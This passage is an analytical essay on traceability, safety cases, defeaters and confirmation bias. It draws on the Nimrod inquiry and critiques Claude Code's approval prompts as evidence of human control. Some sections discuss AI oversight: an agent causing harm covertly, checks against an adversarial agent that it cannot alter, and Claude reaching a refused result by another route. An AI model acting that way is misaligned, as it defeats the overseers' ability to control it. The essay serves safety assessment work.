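A person who writes a satisfaction argument chooses which items to cite, and may cite some that contribute nothing. For software that has a mathematical model, a computer can choose the items instead. Murugesan, Whalen, Ghassabani and Heimdahl proposed this in 2016 and called it "complete traceability". *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) explains how to compute the traceability links.

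They use a model checker, a program that tries to prove that a system can never violate a stated property. Call the system's possible starting states I, the set of equations that govern its behaviour T, and the property P. A successful proof shows that (I, T) ⊢ P. A set of equations C is an "inductive validity core" if it is part of T and is enough for the proof by itself:

$$C \subseteq T \quad\text{and}\quad (I, C) \vdash P$$

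The core is minimal if the property no longer follows when any equation is removed. The simplest way to find a minimal core is to drop each equation in turn, try the proof again, and leave the equation out if the proof still succeeds. This is slow because it takes a new proof attempt for every equation. A faster method identifies the equations needed by the proof the model checker has already found, though it sometimes keeps a few that another proof would not need.

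*Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores* (Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek) applies the idea to an imaginary switch that turns on a device when an aircraft descends below a certain altitude. The aircraft has two altimeters, and the switch turns the device on if either reads low. The property to prove is that the device is on whenever both read low. This property has two minimal cores, one using the first altimeter and one using the second. Three equations, which deal with readings high enough to turn the device off, appear in neither core.

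If an engineer had claimed that those three equations help to meet this requirement, the analysis would have shown the claim to be wrong. It also shows a weakness in the requirement, because the property would still hold if the designers removed either altimeter. If safety depends on having two, somebody needs to write another requirement. Ghassabani (2018) points out in *Inductive Validity Cores* that engineers usually assume a system has a single "golden" set of trace links. The altitude switch has two equally good sets, and an engineer who found only one might wrongly conclude that the other altimeter does nothing.

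Ghassabani and colleagues tested their method on 476 models with a provable property. With the quickest of four solvers, the faster method added an average of 17% to the proof time. A cruder approach, which keeps every equation the property depends on, even indirectly, produced sets about five times as large on average. The proof therefore doesn't need many of the links that an engineer would find by following dependencies. Different solvers and proof techniques usually led to nearly the same core, but for some models the cores had little in common.

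A proof can still mislead people. Suppose the property is "whenever a prompt appears, the command waits for an answer". A program that never shows a prompt satisfies it. Computing the core could reveal this problem, because the proof wouldn't need any of the code that handles answers. It wouldn't reveal a false assumption about users, and Ghassabani and colleagues warn that "proved" systems can fail because of wrong assumptions about the environment or errors in the wording of requirements. An engineer could use this method to show which parts of Claude Code make it wait for an answer, but not whether a tired programmer reads the prompt, because nobody has equations for that.

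More recent tools make finer distinctions, but people still have to interpret the results. *ProofPulse* (2026) analyses programs in Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking. It distinguishes between code that the main specification needs, code that serves only auxiliary steps, and code that no proof needs. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of another verification tool, reports that turning a formal result into certification evidence still takes significant expert effort, because auditors want a structured argument linked to specific requirements.

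### What a mapping commits its author to

Most mappings have no proof behind them, so their meaning depends on what the author meant by each link, which many authors never explain. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a remedy. It covers cybersecurity and privacy documents, where a company may want to know, for example, how far complying with one standard helps it comply with another. Under its method, a mapping's author should first write down who will use the mapping and why, what types of item it covers, in which direction it runs and how exhaustive it will be. The author then chooses one of four mapping styles or designs a new one.

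| Style | What the author states | What this commits the author to |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | A and B are related | Nothing about how they are related |
| Supportive | A supports B, is supported by it, is identical or equivalent to it, or contradicts part of it | For "supports", that A helps to achieve B at least in part |
| Set theory | A equals B, contains it, falls within it or overlaps with it, judged by wording, meaning or function | How the contents of A and B overlap |
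| Structural | A is the parent of B | Only that B comes under A in a document's hierarchy |

An author who writes that A "supports" B can add one of three properties. "Example of" means that A is one way, but not the only way, to achieve B. "Integral to" means that A is necessary to achieve B. "Precedes" means that A has to be in place before B.

The relationship between approval prompts and human control best fits "supports (example of)". Anthropic explains the connection, so it is more than a crosswalk. The prompts aren't integral to human control, because a user could instead control an agent by approving its whole plan. Similarly, NIST's guidance treats a certificate authority, which issues digital credentials to devices, as an example of how to meet a cybersecurity goal about managing identities and credentials.

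"Example of" is a modest claim. It is true if the prompts give people some control, and it leaves open how much, for which users and against which dangers. It would be hard to disprove, since even a badly designed prompt lets an attentive user refuse something. "Integral to" sounds stronger but still doesn't mean that the feature is enough, just as a buckle is integral to a working seat belt but can't protect anyone without the rest of the belt.

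The guidance includes a label, "contrary," that would improve many tables of principles. It applies when part of one item contradicts part of the other. A company could use it for a feature that works against one of its principles, such as a setting that lets an agent act without asking. The company might reply that users who choose the setting are exercising control, but it would then have to explain what it means by control. Scarfone and colleagues also advise authors to record a rationale for each pair and have other experts review a sample, to reduce individual bias. Once the links have precise meanings, software can help with consistency, and *A Tool for Automated Reasoning About Traces Based on Configurable Formal Semantics* (2024) describes one such tool.

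None of the four styles requires the author to test anything, but a mapping can include test results. For example, NIST suggests that the maker of a cryptographic module could map its test results to the requirements of a federal standard. A reader of that mapping can look at the results.

### How traceability works in practice

Traceability in practice often falls well short of the textbook version. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined ten submissions that medical device manufacturers had prepared for their regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to evaluate the products' safety in good time. They write that weak traceability information casts doubt on a product instead of giving confidence in it. Ten submissions is a small sample, but the manufacturers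 knew that a regulator would read their links, so the problems can't be explained only by carelessness about an internal document.

*Mind the Gap* (Rempel et al., 2014) compared seven safety-critical projects with the guidelines that applied to them. All seven had attempted some traceability, but none fully conformed, and required trace paths were missing. The paper also notes that some developers create links after the fact for certification. Such links have some of the weakness of a post hoc mapping, because the person making them knows which cells an auditor expects to be filled. They are still easier to check than a row mapping a feature to a principle, since an auditor can open the test and see whether it exercises the requirement.

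These failures matter because there is reasonable evidence that traceability helps developers. *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015) reports an experiment in which 71 participants carried out maintenance tasks on two software projects, with trace links for half of the tasks. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. This is good evidence that links help people find their way around unfamiliar code, but much weaker evidence that links should persuade an outsider that a system is safe.

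Rempel and Mäder (2017), in *Preventing Defects*, studied 24 open-source projects and found that more complete traceability went with fewer defects. That is closer to what an assessor wants to know, but the study was observational. Careful teams may both keep better links and write better code, so good links could be a sign of quality without causing it. An assessor could still use that sign, as long as developers weren't creating links to impress assessors. A team that fills in its whole matrix the week before an audit can have complete traceability without having worked carefully, so the assessor should check when the links were created as well as how many there are.

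## What does a safety case require that a mapping leaves out?

An assessor can't judge whether a system is safe from trace links alone, even if the set is complete and was made at the right time. Engineers also have to state what "safe" means for the product, who will use it and where, and why the linked tests are enough, which they do in a safety case. Regulators in defence, aviation and healthcare often want to see one before approving a system, and Britain's offshore oil industry adopted the practice after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

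### The parts of the argument

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram, using either Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains the parts of CAE: a claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular object, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. GSN, which came out of the University of York in the 1990s, has different names for much the same parts.

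| Part | What it does | Name in CAE | Name in GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | States what the author wants readers to accept | Claim | Goal |
| Context | Fixes the system, its use, its setting and the meaning of terms | Definitions in a "concretion" step, which makes a vague claim precise | Context |
| Division of the claim | Explains how smaller claims add up to the larger one | Argument | Strategy |
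| Smaller claims | State what must be true for the larger claim to hold | Sub-claims | Sub-goals |
| Evidence | Supplies test results, measurements or analyses | Evidence | Solutions |
| Assumptions | State what the author takes as true without showing it | Assumptions and side claims | Assumptions |

A top claim can be very specific. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial safety case for a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write some of the software for robots that work alongside people. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The claim applies only to a particular model version with particular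 supporting software and permissions, and if any of these changes, the company has to check the case again.

The team had first tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for the same model. That case covered only deployments inside Google, where Google DeepMind could assume good oversight, and only "severe" harm, which Barrett's earlier review took to mean more than $1 billion. A robotics company that buys the model doesn't get Google's oversight with it and can't accept losses on that scale. Readers need to know the setting because a claim that is true in one can be of little use in another, and the principle "Keep humans in control" doesn't specify one.

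### The missing warrant

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) notes that GSN builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument. In Toulmin's model, a fact supports a claim only through a warrant, which is the reason the fact supports the claim. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein) gives the example "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird", where the warrant is that birds can fly. Speakers usually leave the warrant out because listeners can supply it.

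The row on approval prompts contains a similar argument, that Claude Code keeps humans in control because it asks before it changes anything. Its unstated warrant is roughly "if an agent asks people before it acts, they control what it does". This is too strong, because people also have to understand each request and refuse the harmful ones, and the agent has to obey. Adding these conditions would make the warrant more believable, but the prompt alone would no longer be enough to support the conclusion.

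The explanation Anthropic gives beside the feature is a good reason to want human control, but it doesn't show why approval prompts would provide it.

### The approval prompts as a safety argument

Suppose someone at Anthropic had written the missing argument in August 2025. They might have started with the top claim that when a professional programmer runs Claude Code on their own project with the default permissions, the programmer stops at least 95% of the commands that would do serious damage they did not want. The 95% is invented, and a real author would have to defend their figure. They would also have to define "serious damage", for example as losing work that nobody can restore within a day.

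The simplest strategy is to follow one harmful command from the moment Claude proposes it. This produces four sub-claims, which the table lists with what Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 posts contribute to each.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it would need | What the two posts supply |
|---|---|---|
| The user sees a prompt before the command runs | Tests with many kinds of command, checking that a readable prompt appears each time | A statement that Claude Code must ask before it modifies code or systems, but no test results |
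| The user understands what the command would do | A study in which programmers read prompts and explain the likely consequences | Nothing |
| The user refuses | An experiment that plants harmful commands among routine ones and counts refusals | An admission that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts |
| The refusal takes effect | Tests that the command doesn't run, and that Claude doesn't reach the same result by another route | A statement that users can stop Claude whenever they want, but no test results |

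Anthropic also gives part of the context in the posts, where it describes the default permissions and says that users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. It doesn't say which users or harms the claim covers, or how often the prompts have to work. Anthropic did run an experiment on refusals in 2026, a year after it published the mapping.

The warrant for this version is nearly a matter of logic. If the user sees the prompt, understands it and refuses, and the refusal takes effect, the command does no damage. All the serious uncertainty is now in the sub-claims, where people can test it. Writing S, U, R and E for seeing, understanding, refusing and taking effect, the chance of stopping a harmful command is:

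$$P(\text{stopped})\ \geq\ P(S)\times P(U\mid S)\times P(R\mid S,U)\times P(E\mid S,U,R)$$

Each term is the probability of one step given that the earlier ones succeeded. The product is a lower limit because a cautious user may also refuse a command they don't understand. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the product is about 66%. To guarantee 95% by this route, each step would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time. An author with no information about whether users understand the prompts can't put a useful lower limit on the result, even with excellent tests of whether the prompts appear.

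Some of the assumptions are easy to overlook. The user must not already have given lasting permission for that type of command. The damage must also be visible in a single command, but one of Barrett and colleagues' doubts about human review is that harm can be spread over several changes that each look harmless. The user also needs enough time. Porter and colleagues write that people expected to intervene in a system need enough time, knowledge and skill to do so effectively, as well as controls they can easily reach.

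The setting that a safety case assumes can also change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026 an automated check would replace most approval prompts by default in new sessions on several plans. Anyone maintaining a safety argument that relies on those prompts would have to limit it to users who still get them by default and write a new argument for everyone else.

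### Looking for reasons to doubt

An author who has filled in every box may still have looked only for supporting evidence. Safety engineers try to correct for this by listing defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine the argument if true. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as Tweety being a penguin. For the approval prompts, it might be session records showing that programmers approved most of the destructive commands they saw. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as when Tweety turns out to be a bat, or the tests of the prompts turn out to have used an old version of Claude Code. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the warrant even if the evidence is sound. For example, Tweety may belong to a species that flies but be too young to do it. Anthropic's remark about users tuning out prompts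 is an undercutting defeater for its own mapping, because the prompts can appear exactly as described and still give people little control.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses only two of the three labels, rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Separating all three still helps an author decide what to do next, because better tests can remove a doubt about old test results but can't repair a bad warrant.

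Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a keypad for a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and the evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and a log that shows no user errors. They list six doubts about this evidence, which might satisfy many readers. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The log may be inaccurate, may cover too few trials, or may come from unusual users or unusual conditions. In the example, the first four doubts can be eliminated, but the users or the conditions may still have been unusual.

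They write the resulting confidence as 4|6, read "four out of six", meaning that the author has removed four of the six identified doubts. It isn't a fraction or the probability that the claim is true. Confidence grows as the author removes more doubts. This approach is called eliminative induction and goes back to Francis Bacon. On this view, a successful test matters only because of the doubts it eliminates. The existence of Claude Code's approval prompts eliminates the doubt about whether the product can ask for permission, but none of the doubts about its users.

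"Meaningless" is too strong if it implies that a test result can't change a reader's odds until somebody has listed doubts. A more practical problem is that an author can inflate the count of removed doubts by adding trivial ones and then removing them. Goodenough and colleagues partly avoid this by focusing mainly on the doubts that remain. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the rationale, underlying assumptions and severity of each defeater. The rationale matters most when an author dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can then check the reasoning.

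Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby also made the search for defeaters a central part of the method they set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They keep the positive argument for the top claim and use defeaters to challenge it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024), Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby call purely eliminative argument a "contrary approach", because it tries to refute every reason the top claim could be false. Their software supports both approaches.

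The two methods therefore treat unfinished work differently. For Goodenough and colleagues, the keypad claim has some support at 4|6. In Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves the part of the argument it targets unsupported, along with the claims that depend on it, up to the top claim. The team then has to refute the defeater, change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the flaw as a tolerably small risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to advanced AI, and adds that teams need a way to prioritize the most important new doubts that arise after release.

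A refutation has to contain something new. If a critic says that users don't read the prompts, replying that they do only restates the original claim. Anthropic presents Plan Mode as its answer to inattention. In a safety case, this would count as changing the system in response to a defeater, which is legitimate, but the changed system needs its own argument, including evidence that a dangerous step would appear in the plan.

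Bloomfield and colleagues' software treats each step of an argument as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater, which is a recorded doubt about that step. A diagram with no open defeaters may therefore mean that the reviewers answered every doubt, or that nobody raised any. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping refuted defeaters in the file, which lets assessors tell the difference. A table of principles and features usually has no place to record them.

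### A safety case with its doubts left in

The safety case for the fictional robotics company shows what such a record looks like in progress. Four people built it over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They list 18 defeaters with the status and severity of each. One has been superseded, and the other 17 remain at least partly unresolved. Eleven concern the argument, taken from Google DeepMind, that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause harm covertly.

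Some of the doubts, or defeaters, are embarrassing for the team. One is that nobody had derived the 1 in 10,000 target from anything. Another is that employees' behaviour may change in unforeseeable ways as they get used to the agent. The team rated this second doubt as high severity and noted that more evidence or better arguments could not resolve it.

Barrett and colleagues also withdrew a warrant in Google DeepMind's case, the assumption that a company's oversight would work as well against an AI system as against human employees. They found it hard to disprove, but only because it contained no quantity and no measurement could support or undermine it. They write that "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". They left it in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers can see what happened to it.

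They replace it with a claim that could turn out to be false, which is that the company's checks prevent or detect at least a proportion E of harmful changes made by an adversary with stated abilities, without raising more false alarms than the developers can handle. The checks combine human review with automated tests that the agent can't alter, and physical limits on the robots provide protection if the checks fail. The team hasn't yet set a value for E, and it marks the evidence for these checks "to be gathered". The new claim therefore gives no more reason to think the agent is safe than the old one did, but the company now knows what to measure.

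The approval prompts rest on an unstated warrant, "asking people keeps them in control", which has the same fault as the one the team withdrew. It includes no quantity, so no refusal rate, however low, would contradict it. If the team used the 95% claim instead, a single experiment could refute it.

Changing a warrant can also remove doubts too easily. Ten defeaters concerned the old oversight argument, and the team cancelled four of them because the new argument doesn't assume that a human reviewer can outwit the agent. This is reasonable if the new checks work. Barrett and colleagues recognise the danger, and their method prompts authors to ask whether a case is coherent only because it excludes awkward facts or narrows the system's boundary. They report no such problem in their own case. Yet they leave deliberate misuse and honest mistakes by the agent to separate safety cases that the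 project did not write. The top claim allows those two sources a combined risk of 3 in 40,000, which is three quarters of the total.

The work changed the company's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. This result is useful, but it comes from researchers trying out their own method on an invented company, and real safety cases can be superficial too.

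### Building an argument on ethical principles

Porter and colleagues show that the kind of argument used in a safety case can also start from principles. This responds to a company that might say it published principles because it cares about more than physical safety, and that a safety case is the wrong model for privacy or human control. They illustrate their pattern, a GSN template called PRAISE, with an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre.

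The top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. "Ethically acceptable" here means that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. Four principles adapted from medical ethics come below this claim: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing unjustified harm) and respect for human autonomy. Transparency supports all four by providing the information people need to check the other claims.

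A separate part of the argument defends the choice of principles. Most mappings include no such defence, which leaves them open to the charge of ethics shopping. Porter and colleagues claim only that their principles offer a credible way to work towards an ethical outcome. They say the principles are not sufficient for one and may not be necessary.

Each principle becomes a set of claims about named groups. For the robo-taxi, these include passengers, pedestrians and residents, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. An author has to state the benefits and risks for each group, how likely and how important each one is, and how somebody will monitor it for as long as the service runs.

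The part on human autonomy makes five main claims: the system doesn't unduly push people into things, doesn't deceive them, responds to considerations they would endorse, and operates with their informed consent, and people can physically stop it or take over. Approval prompts would mostly support the last claim, and would also support consent if users understand what they are approving. A company that listed only the prompts would therefore leave most of the five claims unsupported. Where people can't intervene, Porter and colleagues want the system to stop safely by itself. They also warn against turning passengers into "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for accidents they had little power to prevent. A programmer who approves a destructive command late in a long session could be in the same position.

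PRAISE deals with conflicts between principles in the part on justice, which sits directly under the top claim. The other parts produce three tables showing who benefits, who bears the remaining risks, and whose autonomy the system limits. The first step is to look for unacceptable combinations in these tables. No group may bear risks without benefit, and a group that benefits only slightly must get more benefit or receive compensation. If changes to the system or its setting can't remove an unacceptable combination, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system. The next step is to check that the system won't entrench existing inequalities, for instance by serving most passengers well but excluding disabled ones.

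Porter and colleagues address the remaining conflicts with reflective equilibrium, a method they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls. Specialists and representatives of the affected groups compare their judgements about the case with ethical principles and with technical, financial and legal facts. They propose adjustments until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. In the robo-taxi example, residents might agree to the service if the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders it when air quality falls below an agreed standard. Taxi drivers might need retraining or new jobs.

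Anthropic's control principle contains a conflict of this kind, between human control and the agent's freedom to work alone. Anthropic acknowledges this and says the right balance depends on the situation. Under PRAISE, Anthropic would have to say who gains and who loses from a particular balance. A programmer who grants Claude lasting permissions saves time. Customers whose records Claude can access bear some of the risk and may gain nothing. Anthropic's mapping treats the programmer as the human whose control matters, so these customers don't appear in it.

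The pattern also has large gaps. Porter and colleagues had not yet tried it on a real system, and they say that methods for measuring many of the benefits, harms and limits on autonomy are still undefined. They leave open what counts as an "undue" limit on autonomy. Because powerful companies could dominate the discussion, Porter and colleagues recommend strong representation for vulnerable groups and an independent participant, such as an ethicist. Even a fair discussion can only settle whether people accept the risks as described. If the company has guessed how often users refuse harmful commands, the actual risk may be much larger than the one in the table that everyone accepted.

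## Do safety cases avoid the same fault?

A safety case can list the right hazard, pass an independent review and still fail to prevent the accident. This happened with the Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft.

### A safety case for a 30-year-old aircraft

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The official UK inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

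The executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions. The manufacturers fitted the first part of the duct in about 1969, added to it in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Work on XV230's safety case began in April 2001, more than 31 years after the aircraft entered service in October 1969, so the people who wrote it were justifying a design that others had already finished.

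The defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The safety case listed the fatal hazard, the risk of fire from the hot duct, as H73. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task. The project team didn't read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought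 this should have been a "wake up call".

He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

The late start does not explain the failure by itself. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, even though work on it would still have begun three decades after the design. This one failed because the people preparing it had already decided on its conclusion. Even so, anyone who looked up H73 in BAE Systems' reports could have seen that the hazard was unresolved. The format gave readers that chance to catch the mistake, which a table of principles and features would not, because it has no row for unresolved hazards.

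In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) lists a dozen faults he found in military safety cases generally. One is "archaeology", which means digging through design and compliance documents from decades past. Another is that safety cases become "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their authors argue that a system is safe without examining what might make it unsafe. He agrees with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, that it is counterproductive to "reverse engineer" the safety case that someone should have written during development. For an old system, they recommend identifying the hazards, checking the controls on each one and deciding what needs fixing.

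A company documenting Claude Code's approval prompts could follow the same advice. It would list the ways a harmful command could get past a tired programmer, instead of asking which principle the prompts express.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had contributed to the aircraft's safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. British regulators also kept safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on air safety cases, uses the Nimrod to illustrate common pitfalls, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation includes the Review's list of faults in its guide for inspectors.

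### Leveson's objection

Some critics think the problem lies in the task itself, not just in bad practice. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that making a safety case encourages confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, because safety engineering is useful mainly for the hazards and flaws it finds.

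The safety engineer Chris Hobbs illustrates this bias with a puzzle in Hobbs and White's *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*. He shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and asks them to discover the rule by proposing further numbers. The rule is that each number must be larger than the one before. People try 12, 14 and 16, hear that all three fit, and wrongly conclude that the rule is even numbers. They discover their mistake only when somebody tries a number like 137, which would fail if they were right. An author who looks for features that fit "human control" is likewise testing only examples they expect to fit.

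Leveson's other remedy is a fixed process. In *NYTimes*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) wrote that a company following a required process doesn't choose which information to give the regulator and can't leave out the negative evidence. This is a good remedy for selective reporting but a weaker one for bias, since an analyst can complete every step of a compulsory hazard analysis and still think only of hazards that are comfortable to consider. Peter Ladkin replied in the same thread, asking why the people who check compliance in civil aviation don't suffer badly from the bias too, if it is such a big problem.

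Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop Britain's offshore safety case rules after the Piper Alpha disaster, reviewed Leveson's paper. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, he accepts that confirmation bias matters and says that British and Australian regulators challenge offshore safety cases rigorously for that reason. He thinks Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator and relies too much on the Nimrod safety case, which he regards as a seriously flawed version of the method. The Nimrod safety case did lack a challenger, since the independent adviser meant to fill that role didn't read the reports.

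Wilkinson also points out that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. He rejects Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. She gives no source, and he says North Sea data don't support it. But the data he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore rules came in, so they can't show whether accidents rose or fell when the rules changed.

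Both agree that there are few rigorous studies. Major accidents are rare, many other things affect them, and nobody can count the disasters that a safety case prevented. Minor injuries are more common but are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the claim that the offshore rules improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies first examined their operations in a structured way when they wrote a safety case. But the review dealt with perceived benefits, and people can perceive benefits in a flawed safety case, as the Nimrod's project team presumably did.

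### What the defenders concede

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins acknowledge more uncertainty than Wilkinson does. They call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak, even though all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, and so had good reason to defend it. The main study of whether safety cases work, which NASA published in 2017, drew on interviews and on earlier literature that included very little systematic research. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe reports of big projects that succeeded with safety cases as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

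They regard confirmation bias as a credible objection. They reject other criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as that developers only produce safety cases at the end of development. They also deny that weak evidence for safety cases means they have no value, because most other safety methods, including strict technical standards, are just as untested. The useful question is whether, and in which settings, a safety case does more good than spending the same money and effort on something else.

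Habli and colleagues sketch a study that could help answer this question. Each group of engineers working on aircraft software would use either a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, or the documents that an aviation software standard already requires. Researchers would check how well each group understood the ways its software could contribute to an accident, then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a clearer argument makes little difference for familiar software, such as a wheel-braking system, but reduces safety events for something new, such as an aircraft that taxis by itself. Habli and colleagues admit that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it. They consider detailed observation of real projects more practical.

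Their claim about false premises needs qualifying. Developers may not always write safety cases at the end, but many do. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, say that engineers have traditionally seen the safety case as a "wrapping up" activity. Richard Hawkins, one of the three York authors, later wrote that ineffective uses of safety cases far outnumber good ones. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), he names confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and paperwork as the main problems, and adds that they reinforce one another. Once a product is complete, the safety case's author is under more pressure to show that it is safe.

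Hawkins's solution is for people writing a safety case to treat the first version of each step as a proposal. Each time they break a claim into smaller claims, they look for challenges to what they have just written before they continue. He illustrates the method with an insulin pump but doesn't test whether it leads to safer pumps. By the standard he set with Habli and Alexander, an illustration like this helps to explain a method but doesn't show that it works elsewhere.

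### Changing the question

There is some direct evidence that asking about danger finds more problems than asking about safety. It comes from Hobbs's employer, BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars, trains and medical devices. The company prepared safety cases for the system in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016. Each satisfied the auditors, who issued certificates under international safety standards.

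For the 2018 certification, the engineers switched to eliminative induction and tried to remove every doubt they could raise. Hobbs (2019) reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* that this exposed more than twenty problems the earlier work had missed. The company fixed some immediately. The rest led to thirteen formal requests to the certification body. In each, the company admitted a departure from the standard and set out a plan to correct it.

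One of the problems concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submit a change for review. Engineers preparing the earlier safety cases had always asked whether programmers followed the rule. They were told yes, and a check of randomly chosen reviews supported this. In 2018 they asked whether anyone could think of a time when the process had not been followed. Some programmers said that people didn't always publish new results when a reviewer sent the code back for changes. This had worried them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

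The comparison has no control group, so a seventh look at the same product might have found new problems whatever the method. Hobbs was also describing his own company's success. He says an ordinary audit could have found all the examples he gives, but six rounds of audits had missed them, which makes the result more worrying for anyone who relies on audits. The question is also easy to reuse. Anthropic could ask its engineers for every case they know of in which Claude Code changed a file without requesting approval, rather than asking them whether it requests approval.

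Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran an experiment to test whether the way people write down a safety argument influences its structure. His 2019 paper cites this work as "some evidence" that GSN diagrams lead to confirmation bias, because the people who draw them set out to support a claim that the system is safe. This is plausible, but one experiment is weak evidence that the notation is to blame, and BlackBerry QNX kept the notation in 2018 and added doubts to it.

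Hobbs also recommends agreeing on the argument before looking for evidence. The engineers show the argument, with no evidence in it yet, to everyone with a stake in the product and ask whether it would convince them if the evidence existed. This makes it harder to build the argument around whatever test results are available, the way a mapping is built around the available features.

Reviewers need checking as well. William Greenwell and colleagues published a catalogue of typical fallacies in safety arguments in 2006, but it can't help a reviewer who hasn't read the argument. Hobbs and colleagues wrote a program that looks for signs that a reviewer hasn't. They tried it on a safety case with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence, written for an example train-control system. The program flagged a 29-page report that a reviewer called Jane Green had approved less than three hours after receiving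 it. She had approved nearly all the verification reports, and casting doubt on her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by about 68%. That figure depends on the confidence levels Hobbs and colleagues chose for their example, but an argument with 42 pieces of evidence may still depend largely on one person having read them.

### The dispute over AI safety cases

Habli has since applied the argument to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of the practice that made it useful. In older industries, engineers are supposed to start the safety case when development starts, change the design in response to the hazards they find, and maintain the case until they retire the system. In the AI literature, the safety case is usually a justification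 for releasing a model that already exists.

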